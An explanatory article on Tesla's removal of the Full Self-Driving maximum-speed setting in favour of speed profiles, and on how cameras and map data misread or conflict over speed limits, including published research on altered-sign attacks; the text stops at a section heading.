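| Driver's choice | Slower | Faster |
|---|---|---|
| Set speed | Stays in force when the limit changes, if it is below both the old limit and the new one | Drops automatically when a lower limit begins |
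| Pedal | After braking, speed control stays off until the driver restarts it | After the driver releases the accelerator, the car returns to its current maximum |
| Default margin relative to the limit | No ban on a margin below it | Banned above it |

Under these rules, a mistaken or reckless request for more speed expires soon, while a cautious request to slow down persists. The driver can still correct the car when it drives too fast or too slowly.

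In Teslas sold in the United States, pressing the accelerator leaves the automated steering on, while pressing the brake turns it off. Drivers who want to keep the automated steering on therefore find it easier to speed up than to slow down, even though their responsibility for the car is a stronger reason to let them slow down.

Lambert's ticket does not fit either of the two wishes exactly. He wanted to drive more slowly than the system, but still 15 km/h above the limit of 50. Under a strict reading of the law, he could not have that setting. Yet removing it did not bring the car down to the limit, because the software then set the speed at 78 km/h.

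## The view that the learned system should choose the speed

Tesla's engineers think drivers shouldn't have to choose a number, so Tesla removed the setting that Lambert wants back. On 3 August 2026 Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's work on AI, wrote on X that "Max speed control is an anti pattern" and that his team was working on "better learning of user's implied preferences". In *Tesla’s AI lead doubles down on FSD’s speed strategy*, Teslarati interpreted the post as confirmation that Tesla has no plans to bring the control back.

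In software engineering, an anti-pattern is a common solution that looks sensible but makes the problem worse. Elluswamy's post did not explain why a maximum speed is one, but Phil Duan, an engineer in Tesla's AI group, had given some of the reasoning in October 2024. "Set speed is a legacy concept from cruise control", he wrote, where the driver picks a target speed and the car tries to match it. He argued that with FSD, the driver should specify only a destination and a driving style, and the system would drive at "the most appropriate speed". He added that "almost all user inputs are considered errors". Magid quotes this post and a later one in which Duan wrote, "Turns out max speed was still too complicated, so we deleted it altogether."

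### Why one number is not enough

Neither engineer set out the argument in full, but it is easy to reconstruct. The right speed depends on traffic, weather, bends and how far ahead the road is visible, which all change much more often than the limit does. Suppose a car needs one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². It stops in 63 metres from 80 km/h and in 40 metres from 60 km/h. If a hedge on a bend cuts the view to 40 metres, the car can go no faster than 60 km/h if it is to stop within the road it can see, even where the limit is 80. A driver using cruise control would have to lower the set speed before the bend and raise it afterwards, whereas a trained network can adjust the speed continuously. Magid, who dislikes the new design, grants that FSD slows down for winding roads and slower traffic.

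This is a good argument against a target speed but a poor one against a maximum, because a car with a maximum of 80 can still take the bend at 60. Tesla had already made the set speed a maximum by version 13, the last version before the change. Not a Tesla App, a news site for owners, quotes Duan as saying that FSD "will unlikely accelerate to match it".

Two objections to a maximum remain. One is that drivers misunderstand it. Not a Tesla App reported that many first-time users of version 13 were confused when the car didn't reach the speed they had selected. On motorways it often stayed far below that speed, and it often slowed down again after a tap on the accelerator. Duan's remark that the setting was "too complicated" fits this experience, but better labelling might also have solved the problem.

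The other objection is that a maximum speed can block a manoeuvre. Owners on a Cybertruck forum, including REM, discussed a car that is already driving at its maximum and needs to change lanes, while another car in the next lane is a couple of lengths behind and moving at the same speed. The first car can't speed up to make room, and slowing down may not work either. Driving 5 mph faster would widen the gap by 20 metres in nine seconds. Dropping back behind the other car at the same difference in speed would take about twice as long, because that car has to pass first. This real but small problem is a reason to let the car exceed the driver's maximum for a few seconds, or to let the driver press the accelerator, and neither requires removing the maximum.

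### How the profiles replaced the number

Tesla began releasing version 14 on 7 October 2025. It added a fourth speed profile, Sloth, to Chill, Standard and Hurry, according to Tesla Oracle's *Tesla FSD v14 comes with the laziest speed profile named ‘Sloth’* (2025). Version 14.1.2 added Mad Max shortly afterwards. The right scroll wheel, which drivers had used to adjust the maximum speed, now changed the profile.

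Tesla warns in its release notes for version 14.1.4, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20* (2025), that the speed FSD chooses "may differ from the speed limit". It adds, "The more assertive the profile, the higher the max speed." So some form of maximum speed still exists, but the driver can no longer choose it directly.

Tesla doesn't publish these maximums. Magid tried four of the profiles in version 14.1.4, and Teslarati's *Tesla tinkering with Speed Profiles on FSD v14.2.1 has gone too far* gives one tester's impressions of a version from late November 2025. The speeds in each account come from one driver on a few roads.

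| Profile | Choice of lane, according to Tesla | Speeds the testers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | More conservative than Chill | Within the limit (Magid) |
| Chill | Slower lanes, very few lane changes | A couple of mph over the limit (Magid) |
| Standard | Not described | About 70 mph in a 65 zone (Magid); 4–5 mph over (Teslarati) |
| Hurry | More frequent lane changes | 75 mph in a 65 zone (Magid); 10 mph over and no more (Teslarati) |
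| Mad Max | More frequent lane changes than Hurry | Close to the speed of traffic (Teslarati) |

If Teslarati's tester was right, Standard and Hurry worked in that version much like the old offset, with Tesla choosing the margin. He disliked this because he thought the car should match the speed of traffic, which was moving at more than 80 mph in a 55 mph zone on a busy shopping weekend. Duan had promised a speed suited to the situation, which is closer to what the tester wanted than to the fixed margin over the limit that he seemed to find.

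A profile also combines choices that a driver may want to make separately. Someone who wants frequent lane changes at a legal speed can't have them, because the profiles that change lanes more often also drive faster. Tesla sees the lane changes as a large part of the appeal. When an owner praised Mad Max, Elluswamy replied that denser traffic "showcases its decision making", according to Teslarati's *Tesla exec hints at FSD Mad Max mode’s killer feature*.

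The profile names don't guarantee a stable speed, either. In January 2026, Teslarati posted that Mad Max had at one point driven at 32 mph in a 35 mph zone while the traffic ahead pulled away. Tesla's US manual described Sloth as driving "under" the limit in May 2026, but "at or below" it by August. Drivers may have to relearn what a profile does after an update.

Tesla saves the profile a driver selects in that driver's stored settings and keeps it for later journeys. An American driver who chooses Mad Max will therefore still have it the next day, while the European offset now resets to zero each time the car starts.

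### Contextual speed in Europe

Drivers of Tesla's European system can still set a maximum speed. The part of that system closest to Duan's idea is a setting called contextual speed. Tesla's June 2026 manual for the Netherlands lists it separately from the speed offset, which adds a fixed percentage. Contextual speed lets the system adjust the maximum "dynamically", based on what the cameras detect around the car.

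Tesla's short description doesn't specifically mention traffic, and it omits Traficom's condition that the detected limit must be doubtful.

Suppose again that the camera reads 60 km/h on a Finnish highway where the limit is 80. A 10 per cent offset is too small to correct the error. If the other cars are doing 80, contextual speed could raise the maximum to the legal limit without any action from the driver. Contextual speed is a better remedy than an offset for a misread sign, because it responds to the particular error.

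Now suppose the limit really is 60, the car has read it correctly, and the other drivers are speeding at 80. According to Traficom's description, the maximum should stay at 60. But the system has the same reading of 60 and the same traffic at 80 as before. If it treats the traffic as evidence that the reading is wrong, it will follow the speeding drivers. To avoid this, it needs other evidence about the sign, such as how clearly the camera captured it or whether the map agrees. Contextual speed is therefore defensible as a correction for doubtful limits, but only if the system can accurately estimate how reliable its reading is. Neither Tesla's manual nor Traficom's account explains how it does this.

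The settings may not be final. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission has confirmed that Tesla must make further safety changes before it can receive EU-wide approval.

The European system also weakens the case for removing the number in America. Lautier reports in *Tesla : fini le pilote automatique à 150 km/h* that the update that cut the offset to 10 per cent contains version 14.2.2.6 of the software. American drivers have the same generation of software but get only profiles. Tesla can evidently combine a recent learned system with a limit on its speed, so the American design is not a technical necessity.

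### Learning what the driver wants

Elluswamy's alternative to a maximum is a car that infers the speed its driver would like. For example, if a driver often brakes on the same residential street, the system could learn to drive more slowly there. Elon Musk described something similar in July 2026, replying to an owner who complained that FSD left the fast lane too often. He wrote that cars would in future remember drivers' actions and take their preferences into account, according to *Tesla научится ездить «как вы»* (2026). The report's examples mostly concern lanes, routes and parking. Only Elluswamy tied the idea to the missing speed control, and he presented it as work in progress.

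A Chinese analysis, 华尔街见闻's *特斯拉FSD新能力曝光*, compares the plan to the way chatbots store information about their users. It describes a base driving model shared by every car, with a thin layer on top that stores how one person prefers to be driven, within safe bounds. Such a layer could record, for example, that a driver likes 70 mph on an empty motorway but 60 in heavy rain, which a single maximum speed setting cannot do.

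A driver's actions are harder to interpret than a speed setting. Someone who brakes on a clear road may prefer a lower speed, or may have noticed a child behind a parked car. Learning also takes time. A driver who sets a maximum speed gets the lower speed on the first trip, whereas one who relies on learned preferences has to correct the car repeatedly before it adapts. On an unfamiliar road in freezing rain, the system may have no earlier corrections to learn from.

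A system that learns from drivers could also learn their bad habits. Yeniçağ's *Otomotivde yapay zekâ kişiselleşiyor* reports that it is unclear how far Tesla would filter out habits such as speeding, or whether the system would treat them as preferences. Industry sources expect Tesla to remove risky data using the menu in which drivers give feedback on their interventions. If Tesla doesn't remove it, a driver who regularly presses the accelerator to do 95 where the limit is 80 could end up with a car that does 95 by itself. Tesla could avoid this by having the system learn only preferences that keep the car at or below the limit.

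### Other makers and driverless cars

Other companies share Tesla's hope of building a car that learns its driver's tastes. 华尔街见闻 reports that the smart-car industry has for years promised cars that understand drivers better the more they drive, but that most companies are still competing over how well their systems drive in general. The promise concerns learned preferences, though, and a company can pursue those while still letting the driver set a maximum speed. In countries that apply UN Regulation 171, makers of supervised systems must let drivers set one unless an authority exempts them.

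In a driverless car, the system has to choose the speed. Magid thinks the setting is missing because Tesla is trying to build such cars. He contrasts FSD with Waymo, Google's sister company, whose driverless taxis operated only in areas that it had mapped and tested. FSD can drive almost anywhere, including on roads that nobody has checked, and relies on a supervising driver to catch its mistakes. So the driverless case doesn't justify taking controls away from a driver who still has to supervise. It also doesn't show that the system should be free to exceed the limit, because a driverless taxi can adjust its speed for bends and fog while staying within the limit.

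### What a supervisor can still do

The most serious objection to Tesla's design is that a driver supervising the system can't correct it without a way to tell it what he wants. Lambert argues in Electrek that a driver may know how fast he can sensibly drive on a particular street, and writes, "A preset mode can't know any of that."

Tesla can reply that the driver can still choose a calmer profile with the scroll wheel, brake, or switch the system off. These remedies are enough to prevent most dangerous speeds if the driver reacts in time, but they are much less useful for ordinary adjustments. There are only five profiles, and a driver who finds Sloth too fast has no slower one to choose. Changing profile can also be abrupt. Teslarati's tester found that switching from Mad Max to Hurry slowed the car sharply enough to shift his body forward. Braking and switching off both end the automated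 steering, so the driver has to take over the driving when he only wanted to correct the speed.

These remedies also work against Tesla's aim of getting drivers to switch FSD off less often. Ryan Cowan, an Australian owner, told Elluswamy in reply that incorrect speed zones were his main reason for switching it off. A maximum speed would help him where the car uses a limit that is too high, but not where it uses one that is too low. Teslarati's writer, who had used FSD for more than 72 per cent of his miles since version 14 came out, said he changed profile "constantly" and often worried about a ticket even in Standard.

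Another owner, Jeremy Judkins, accepted the design on the condition that Tesla start "accepting liability for speeding tickets". Tesla's position would then be consistent, because the company that chose the speed would also pay the fines. As long as the driver pays them, Tesla has much better reasons for letting the system choose the speed below a maximum than for refusing to let the driver set that maximum.

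## How cameras misread speed-limit signs

A legal cap, a speed offset and contextual speed all start from the limit the car takes to be in force, which often comes from its camera. Sign recognition has to find the sign in the image, read the number, track the sign from frame to frame, determine whether it applies to this car and later detect where the limit ends. A mistake at any of these steps can give the car the wrong limit. In Johanna.be's tests around Brussels, Tesla's system often recognised a 30 sign but still showed the wrong limit.

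### Finding and reading the sign

A speed-limit sign is tiny in the camera's picture until the car is close to it. Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving*, a study from the chipmaker Qualcomm, report that a sign 200 metres away can cover as little as 10 by 10 pixels. Halving the distance doubles the sign's width and height in the picture, so the same sign covers 20 by 20 pixels at 100 metres and 40 by 40 at 50. A car doing 130 km/h travels 50 metres in 1.4 seconds.

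Many things can spoil these few good views. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist*, a page from an owner's manual, lists dirt, rain, snow, fog, shadows and objects that hide part of the sign. Honda's *Traffic Sign Recognition System Limitations* adds high speed and electronic signs that are too bright or too dark. Neither company says how often its system fails in these conditions.

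The lamps in electronic signs usually flash many times a second, too fast for the eye to notice. A camera with a short exposure can catch some of them while they are off, so the number looks incomplete or flickers from frame to frame. *Vision-Language Work Zone Intelligence for Safety-Critical Speed Regulation of Mixed-Autonomy Vehicles* (2026) reports a test of sign-reading software on seven electronic message boards filmed at roadworks. The software read the correct limit on the three boards that the camera captured clearly. It could not reliably read the other four, which were blurry or incomplete, mostly because of rain and poor light.

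Software can also mistake other signs for speed-limit signs. Torque News reported complaints from Kia owners whose cars read signs for roads numbered 9H and 9D as 90 mph limits. If the driver has set the cruise control to follow the detected limit, the car may accelerate towards 90 mph.

A common mistake with real speed-limit signs is to confuse digits of similar shape. In experiments for *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025), software often mistook a 20 sign for a 70. It also confused school-crossing signs with cycle-crossing signs, which is less dangerous because both warn drivers to watch out. In *Weight Limit Sign seen as Speed Limit*, a thread on a forum for owners of Ford's Mustang Mach-E, a driver said his car showed a limit of 70 in a school car park where the posted limit was 10.

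Some of these errors are easy to reject without a better camera. Auto Express suggests programming cars in the UK not to accept limits that don't exist there, such as 100 mph. The same check would reject 90 mph in the United States. It would not catch the car park error, since 70 is a valid limit elsewhere.

### Following the sign from frame to frame

A camera takes many pictures of each sign, and software links them so that it can combine the readings. As the car approaches, the sign grows in the picture and moves outwards faster and faster. Tracking software that assumes the sign moves across the picture at a constant speed can lose it just when it becomes legible.

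Lazar and colleagues tested sign detection on scenes they had chosen for their difficulty. Their detector found 73 per cent of signs when it treated each frame separately. Adding either of two standard trackers reduced this to 68 or 69 per cent, because the trackers discarded correct detections along with false ones. With a tracker that allowed for the signs' accelerating movement in the image, the detector found 74 per cent.

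The remaining misses often have a common cause, so repeated views of a sign make up for fewer of them than they would if the misses were independent. Snow that hides the number in the first frame also hides it in the fifth, and a dirty 3 that looks like an 8 may look like one throughout the approach. If misses were independent, software with a 26 per cent chance of missing a sign in each frame would miss it in five frames running only about once in 800 approaches.

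It would help if software could at least tell when its view is poor, as contextual speed requires. Lazar and colleagues trained one classifier to judge whether a sign was readable. It accepted 93 per cent of readable signs, but about one in nine of the signs it accepted was unreadable. A second classifier estimated how much of a sign was hidden, in steps of a quarter, but correctly identified only 36 per cent of the signs that were three-quarters hidden.

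### Deciding whether the sign applies

The Qualcomm system combines a camera with lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance and detects the reflective coating on signs. In more than 2,500 hours of driving in over 60 countries, it missed 0.49 per cent of signs. Working out which signs mattered to the car was harder. The researchers' better rule accepted a sign if it stood within five metres of the nearest lane and inside an area drawn around the lanes. This rule kept 89 per cent of the relevant signs, but 36 per cent of the signs it accepted were irrelevant.

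These figures cover all kinds of traffic signs and only the geometric part of the decision. The full system also checks whether a sign's content applies to the car's path, but the study has no separate result for that check. Still, the gap between half a per cent and 36 per cent suggests that finding signs is no longer the main difficulty for a well-equipped car.

A sign's distance from a road is a poor guide to whether it applies to that road. For example, a 50 sign at the start of a motorway exit may stand only a few metres from the main carriageway, where the limit is 120. Honda and Kia both warn about signs in this position. Extra frames don't help, because the camera may capture the 50 perfectly in every one. On a side street beside a main road, a car may instead pick up the main road's higher limit.

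Signs for other vehicles cause similar errors. In the Mach-E thread, one owner said he switched the feature off after his car read a speed limit for trucks and slowed unexpectedly on an interstate. Honda's CR-V manual, on ManualsLib, warns about speed-limit stickers on the backs of lorries. These stickers can stay in view much longer than a roadside sign, because a car may follow the same lorry for an hour.

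Honda's list also includes supplementary plates, which are difficult partly because their text is small. If the letters on a plate are a fifth as tall as the number above it, the car has to be five times closer for them to be as many pixels tall. If the number is legible at 100 metres, the plate would be legible only at 20 metres, a distance the car covers in less than a second at 80 km/h. After reading the plate, the car still has to determine the time, or whether the road counts as wet.

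### From cropped images to the road

Developers often test sign recognition on images cropped to a single sign. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces the largest such test so far, with more than a million images of 454 kinds of sign from around the world. The paper compares 19 models, including ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text.

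| Cropped images in the test | ResNet50 correct | CLIP correct |
|---|---|---|
| All signs | 92.6% | 95.3% |
| Images smaller than 30 by 30 pixels | 87.7% | 93.1% |
| Rare kinds of sign | 83.8% | 92.9% |
| Signs from datasets and regions left out of training | 89.0% | 93.5% |

CLIP had the best overall score, and its accuracy fell by only about two percentage points on small, rare or foreign signs. But software given a cropped image skips most of the task, because it doesn't have to find the sign or decide whether it applies to the car. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road-scene datasets, therefore treats finding signs in a whole scene as a separate task. Errors also accumulate across steps. A system that got each of five steps right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would get all five right only 77 per cent of the time.

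The choice of test images can also make the software look more accurate than it is on the road. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a collection of Indian night-time images that leaves out frames with severe glare or motion blur. Because a car can't discard such frames, the researchers also prepared continuous video from the same routes, in which the software has to process every frame. Some of the video shows signs with non-standard shapes or lettering, and types of sign that were not in the training images.

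Detecting signs in whole scenes also seems to suffer more from a change of country than reading cropped signs does. Lazar and colleagues trained a detector on data from 14 European countries and scored it on average precision, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding every sign, marking its position accurately and avoiding false detections. It scored 0.55 on European roads and 0.38 on Qualcomm's worldwide data. The sensors were identical, so the drop came from the roads and signs. Training on the worldwide data raised the score to 0.65. Studies that test each country separately can't reveal such a drop. *Squeeze-Aware-YOLO* (October 2026) tests a detector on Chinese, Bangladeshi and German signs after training it afresh for each, and lists the lack of a test across datasets as a limitation.

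The effect of weather is less obvious. In the Qualcomm tests, the system missed 0.72 per cent of signs in fog and 0.52 per cent in clear weather, but only 0.27 per cent in heavy snow. It missed fewer at night than by day, and its worst result, 1.16 per cent, came on motorways. The researchers think drivers slow down in snow, which gives the camera more frames of each sign, and that reflective signs stand out in headlights at night. They caution that the people checking the results may also have overlooked distant signs in the dark. These figures cover only signs that the system failed to find, not signs whose numbers it misread.

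A camera-only system did much worse at the American roadworks in the work-zone study. In about 35 minutes of driving, the cars passed 39 fixed signs with limits of 25 or 55 mph. The software recognised 21 of them (54 per cent), and most of the misses came in rain at night or in heavy fog. It made one false detection and never reported one limit as the other. The researchers had tuned it to report nothing when its confidence was low. Because roadworks repeat their signs, it still recognised the first or second sign in nine of the ten recordings.

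*SafeStudent Driving* (2026) reports an average accuracy of 83 per cent in finding, classifying and reading signs in 12 recordings of real driving. The system ran on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap, small computer, so the result is weak evidence about cars on sale, but its errors are familiar. Light and distance affected accuracy most, and a single wrong digit made a reading useless.

*Analysis of Market-Ready Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Cars* (Babić, Babić and colleagues, 2023) is a rare direct comparison of production cars. The researchers drove 17 cars from 14 brands past speed-limit and no-overtaking signs on a test field. The cars misread 5 per cent of the unaltered signs, even in these controlled conditions. Accuracy differed between brands, and small changes to a sign's design could reduce it drastically. The study first appeared in 2021, so newer cars may do better.

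### Tests with altered signs

Someone could also deliberately make the kind of small changes to a sign that cause errors by accident. The security company McAfee published the best-known demonstration in 2020, after an 18-month project. Its researchers first used stickers to fool their own image classifier, then tried similar stickers on a 35 mph sign in front of two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X. The cars' Mobileye cameras read the sign as 85, and still did after the researchers had reduced the stickers to one short strip of black tape on the first digit.

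The researchers then tested whether the false limit could change the car's speed. In one of these Teslas, double-tapping the cruise control lever set the speed to the limit the car had detected. After a double tap, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph, and the researchers braked well before it got there. The driver had to request the detected limit, and only the first version of this cruise control worked this way.

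The result was already partly out of date. Tesla had stopped using Mobileye's cameras in 2016, as CBS News noted in its report on the test. McAfee also tried the tape on a 2020 car with Mobileye's latest camera, which did not appear to misread the sign, though McAfee called this testing "very limited". Loveday (October 2020) reported in *Tesla Model 3 Traffic Sign Recognition Tricked With Fake Signs* that a British YouTube channel had changed the limit in a newer Tesla with complete fake signs. These are a different problem, because a camera that reads a convincing fake correctly has made no error. Only other information, such as a map, could expose the fake.

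*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), presented at the NDSS 2025 security conference, tested more recent cars. Earlier researchers had made printed patterns that stop software from detecting a sign at all, but had mostly tried them on academic models. Wang and colleagues reproduced three of these methods and tried them on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, each from one of the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. They promised the manufacturers not to reveal which result belonged to which car.

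Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read a 25 mph sign, making five pairs of car and sign. The researchers tested each pair with three methods, each in two versions, and tried each of the 30 combinations three times. Two combinations hid a stop sign from the same car every time. The other 28 had no effect, including all 18 with a speed-limit sign. The success rate was under 7 per cent, whereas the original papers had reported an average of 52 per cent for patterns moved from one model to another.

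This is reassuring only about patterns meant to hide a sign. McAfee's tape changed the number instead, so a current car might resist every pattern that Wang and colleagues tried and still read a taped 3 as an 8. Wang and colleagues also ran their tests at 5 mph on a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, which gave the cameras an unusually long and clear view of each sign.

### What sign memory keeps

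Wang and colleagues think that the cars resisted the patterns partly because they store signs in memory. To test this, they parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds and then hid the sign for up to a minute. In every trial, all three cars that could read speed limits displayed the limit when driven past the sign's location. Ordinary tracking software discards a hidden object within about three seconds, but these cars had stored the sign with its location and displayed the limit only once they reached it.

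Storing the location makes sense because a new limit begins at the sign. It also protects the car from brief disturbances. Suppose the camera has five chances to detect the sign during the approach, each with an even chance of failure, and one detection is enough to store it. If the failures are independent, the car misses the sign only when all five attempts fail, about 3 per cent of the time. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some attacks fell from a published 50 to 90 per cent to 6.6 per cent or less.

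Repeated readings also give the software more chances to make a mistake. If it has a 5 per cent chance of misreading the sign at each of the five moments, it makes at least one false reading in 23 per cent of approaches. A system that stored the first number it read would therefore run a serious risk of storing the wrong limit. Requiring several frames to agree reduces this risk, but it also makes the car more likely to miss a sign that is visible only briefly. The software at the American roadworks showed this trade-off, making few false readings but missing many signs.

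The car needs a second kind of memory to keep using a sign's limit after passing it. I-CAR, a training organisation for the car repair trade, notes that some systems save recognised signs after displaying them. A misreading that lasted a second can then set the limit for many kilometres.

The car also needs to detect when a limit ends. Suppose roadworks lower the limit from 100 to 60 km/h and a lorry hides the sign that ends the restriction. If the next sign is five kilometres further on, a car that relies on its camera will spend five minutes at 60 among traffic doing 100. If the lorry instead hides the 50 sign at the edge of a village, the car enters the village with a stored limit of 80. Engineers could make the car discard a limit after a turn or a certain distance, but on a long road without repeat signs it would then discard limits that still apply. The car can't tell from the camera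 alone whether it missed a sign or there was none, but an accurate map can supply the correct limit.

### Natural errors and deliberate ones

The natural errors are well documented on real roads, though their frequency is not. Johanna.be's measurements in Brussels are the most systematic evidence. The drivers' stories about 9H, the truck limit and the school car park are unverified, and people post about failures far more readily than about signs their car read correctly. But Honda and Kia, which have little reason to invent faults in their own products, describe several of the same kinds of error in their manuals.

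The evidence on deliberate attacks comes from demonstrations. McAfee's researchers altered their own sign and braked before the car reached the false limit, and Wang and colleagues worked in an empty car park. McAfee described its work as "highly academic at this time". None of these studies reports an attacker making a car speed on a public road.

In *80MPH Speed Limit Sign detected?!?*, a post on the Mach-E forum, the owner PWRPNY says that the car showed a limit of 80 on a motorway exit with a 30 mph sign. A black sticker on the sign made the 3 look like an 8. A similar story in another thread may be about the same sign. The owner doesn't say who put the sticker there or why, and nothing suggests that it was meant to fool cars. If the account is accurate, ordinary vandalism produced nearly the same error as McAfee's tape, several years later and in another make of car.

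Protection against natural errors would therefore also stop some attacks, and it is more urgent than protection against attacks because dirt, exits and lorries are common. Natural errors are also the best reason for letting drivers overrule the detected limit, but drivers can correct only the errors they notice. A detected limit of 90 on a country road is obviously wrong, but a driver who missed the sign has no reason to doubt a limit of 60 in a 50 zone.

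## How map data goes wrong and how it is combined with signs

A map can reveal that the camera misread a sign, even when the driver missed the sign too, because the map's speed limit doesn't depend on what the camera saw. The *Intelligent speed assistance protocol* from IIHS, an American road-safety institute funded by insurers, describes cars that use either GPS-linked limits or cameras. Other cars use both. *Digital Map Quality Assessment Framework for In-Vehicle Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Systems* (van der Laan, de Laine and Leonard, 2025) describes the camera and the map as complementary. In its ISA rules, the European Commission calls a camera combined with satellite positioning and a digital map "the preferred option with the greatest reliability".

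### What a map adds

A digital map stores a speed limit for each segment of road. It is most useful for implicit limits, which depend on the country and the type of road. According to the catalogue of signs in the Commission's rules, a motorway sign means 120 km/h for a car in Belgium, 130 in Czechia and 140 in Bulgaria. A camera can't always distinguish a fast country road from an expressway, but the map records the type of road.

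Knowing the country is sometimes not enough to tell which limit a sign sets. The catalogue lists 50 km/h for the sign at the edge of a Belgian town, but 30, the general limit in Brussels, is also allowed if the car can work out which region it is in. A car that can't may use the more common limit, so it can show 50 on a Brussels street where the limit is 30, and the official road test will count that as correct.

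A map also covers roads with no sign in view. When a driver pulls out of a car park onto a main road, the camera may not see a sign for several kilometres. With a map, the car can look up the new road's limit at once instead of having to keep the one it held when the driver parked. TomTom's *Whitepaper ADAS Map Speed Limits* argues that a car probably can't reach the EU's 90 per cent accuracy without map data. TomTom sells such data, but the long gaps between signs make the claim plausible.

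### The value of advance notice

The third benefit is time to brake. Suppose a car is doing 100 km/h and the limit ahead drops to 50 km/h. Braking gently at 1.5 m/s², the car needs about 193 metres to slow down. With a correct map, it can start braking that far before the sign and pass it at 50 km/h.

A car that relies only on a camera and first reads the sign from 80 metres away passes it at about 83 km/h. It needs another 113 metres, or six seconds, to slow to 50 km/h. To reach 50 km/h by the sign, it would have to brake at 3.6 m/s², above the ISA rules' maximum of 3 m/s².

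The Commission permits a car to anticipate a change of limit in this way, but the car then has to act before its camera can confirm the limit on the map. In the same example, the car has already slowed to 75 km/h by the time it is 80 metres from the sign. If the authority removed that limit after the map was last updated, the car has slowed by 25 km/h for no reason, and the driver behind had no warning. A designer can reduce the effect of such a mistake by letting the car coast at first and brake only once the camera has detected the sign.

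### How the stored limit goes wrong

A new limit reaches the car in stages. The road authority sets it, the map company finds out, the carmaker releases a new map and the car installs it. A car that gets one new map a year receives a change six months late on average, even if the other stages take no time. With quarterly updates, the slowest that earn points from Euro NCAP, the average delay is six weeks.

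EU law is now meant to speed up the early stages. Since January 2025, speed-limit data must be available through national access points, which are public portals for traffic data. Map and traffic services have to use the data that authorities publish there once it is good enough. When van der Laan and colleagues wrote their guideline, their trade association was still working out how good the data had to be.

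The last stage depends partly on the owner. The ISA rules hold the manufacturer to the same accuracy for 14 years after it builds the car, but let it charge for map updates after seven. If the owner doesn't pay for them, the map goes out of date. Official checks on cars already in production won't reveal this, because testers have to take the latest available update into account.

Whether an outdated map shows speed limits that are too high or too low depends on whether authorities have been lowering or raising them. In a city that has cut its limits from 50 to 30 km/h, the map shows a limit 20 km/h too high on every street that changed.

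At roadworks, where people are working beside the traffic, the limit stored in the map is usually too high. For example, the map may still have the normal limit of 100 while the crew's signs show 60. Live reports from other cars can correct this, but if nobody cancels them when the crew leaves, the car's limit will then be too low. For a variable limit, a stored map can usefully record only that the limit varies.

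The car can also look up the wrong road on a correct map. Satellite positions are often several metres out, and more between tall buildings. Suppose the sideways error has a standard deviation of 5 metres, and a service road runs 20 metres from a motorway. Software that picks the nearest road will choose the wrong one whenever the error exceeds 10 metres towards the other road, which happens about 2 per cent of the time. If the roads are 10 metres apart, this rises to 16 per cent.

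Real software also uses the car's heading and the roads it has just been on. These help least at a motorway exit, where both roads point almost the same way. If the slip road leaves at an angle of 5 degrees, the two are 9 metres apart after 100 metres. If the software picks the wrong road, a car that stays on the motorway may brake for the slip road's limit of 50, and one that has left may keep the motorway's 120 into the bend. Where one road crosses above another, both have the same position on the map. The ISA rules require positioning equipment to work with the EU's Galileo satellites and with EGNOS, a service that corrects satellite positions, but they set no minimum accuracy.

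### When the map and the camera disagree

Suppose the map gives a limit of 80, the camera reads 50, and maps of this kind are right 95 per cent of the time. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the limit is 50 wherever the map is wrong. The camera reads a true 50 correctly 95 per cent of the time, and reports a false 50 on 1 per cent of roads where the limit is 80.

Out of 10,000 such roads, 500 have a limit of 50, and the camera reads 475 of them as 50. The other 9,500 have a limit of 80, and the camera reports a false 50 on 95 of those. So the camera reports 50 on 570 roads and is right on 475. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

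P(limit is 50 | camera reads 50) = (0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.83

When the camera reads a limit of 50 and the map gives a different one, the car should use the camera's reading. The map is wrong on 5 per cent of roads, but false readings of 50 are even rarer.

How much a camera reading can be trusted depends on where the car is. If signs for the slip road near motorway exits raise the rate of false readings to 5 per cent, the camera reports a false 50 on 475 roads. That equals the number of true readings of 50, so the chance that the limit is 50 falls to 50 per cent. If the car instead has a report of roadworks ahead, the map is right on only 70 per cent of such stretches, and the camera has its original rate of false readings, a reading of 50 is 98 per cent likely to be correct.

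Carmakers rarely publish how their cars resolve such conflicts. They can choose from four simple rules, each of which works well in some places and badly in others.

| Rule | Roadworks sign shows 50, map has 80 | Exit sign shows 50, map has 120 for the motorway | Error it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign first | 50, correct | 50, wrong | Obeying signs meant for other roads or vehicles |
| Map first | 80, wrong | 120, correct | Keeping limits that have since changed |
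| Most recent | 50, but perhaps only until the next map segment | 50 until the next map segment | Replacing a correct limit with a newer wrong one |
| Confidence-weighted | 50, if the car rates the sign as clear | 120, if the car allows for false readings near exits | Trusting a source that is wrong but looks reliable |

The Commission prefers signs, according to its recitals, and one of its tests nearly enforces that preference. Testers put up speed-limit signs whose positions are not in the car's map. On a public road, these must differ from the signs that normally stand there. The car has to show each new limit in time, so a car that always used its map over its camera would fail unless it had live data. No test covers the opposite case, in which the camera picks up an exit sign and the map is right. TomTom, by contrast, interprets Euro NCAP's ratings as an indication that map data is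 preferable.

Confidence-weighting is the best rule in principle, since it amounts to doing the Bayes calculation on the road. But it needs realistic error rates for each kind of place, and it assumes that the map and the camera err independently. That assumption is getting weaker. Highways News' *TomTom launches Unified Speed Restrictions for higher-precision speed data* describes a service that merges unsigned limits, roadside sign recognition, data from moving vehicles and live information. If the cars that supplied the data misread the same exit sign, the map will contain the error. The next car's camera may then misread the sign in the same way, so both sources will give the same wrong limit.

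### What the official test measures

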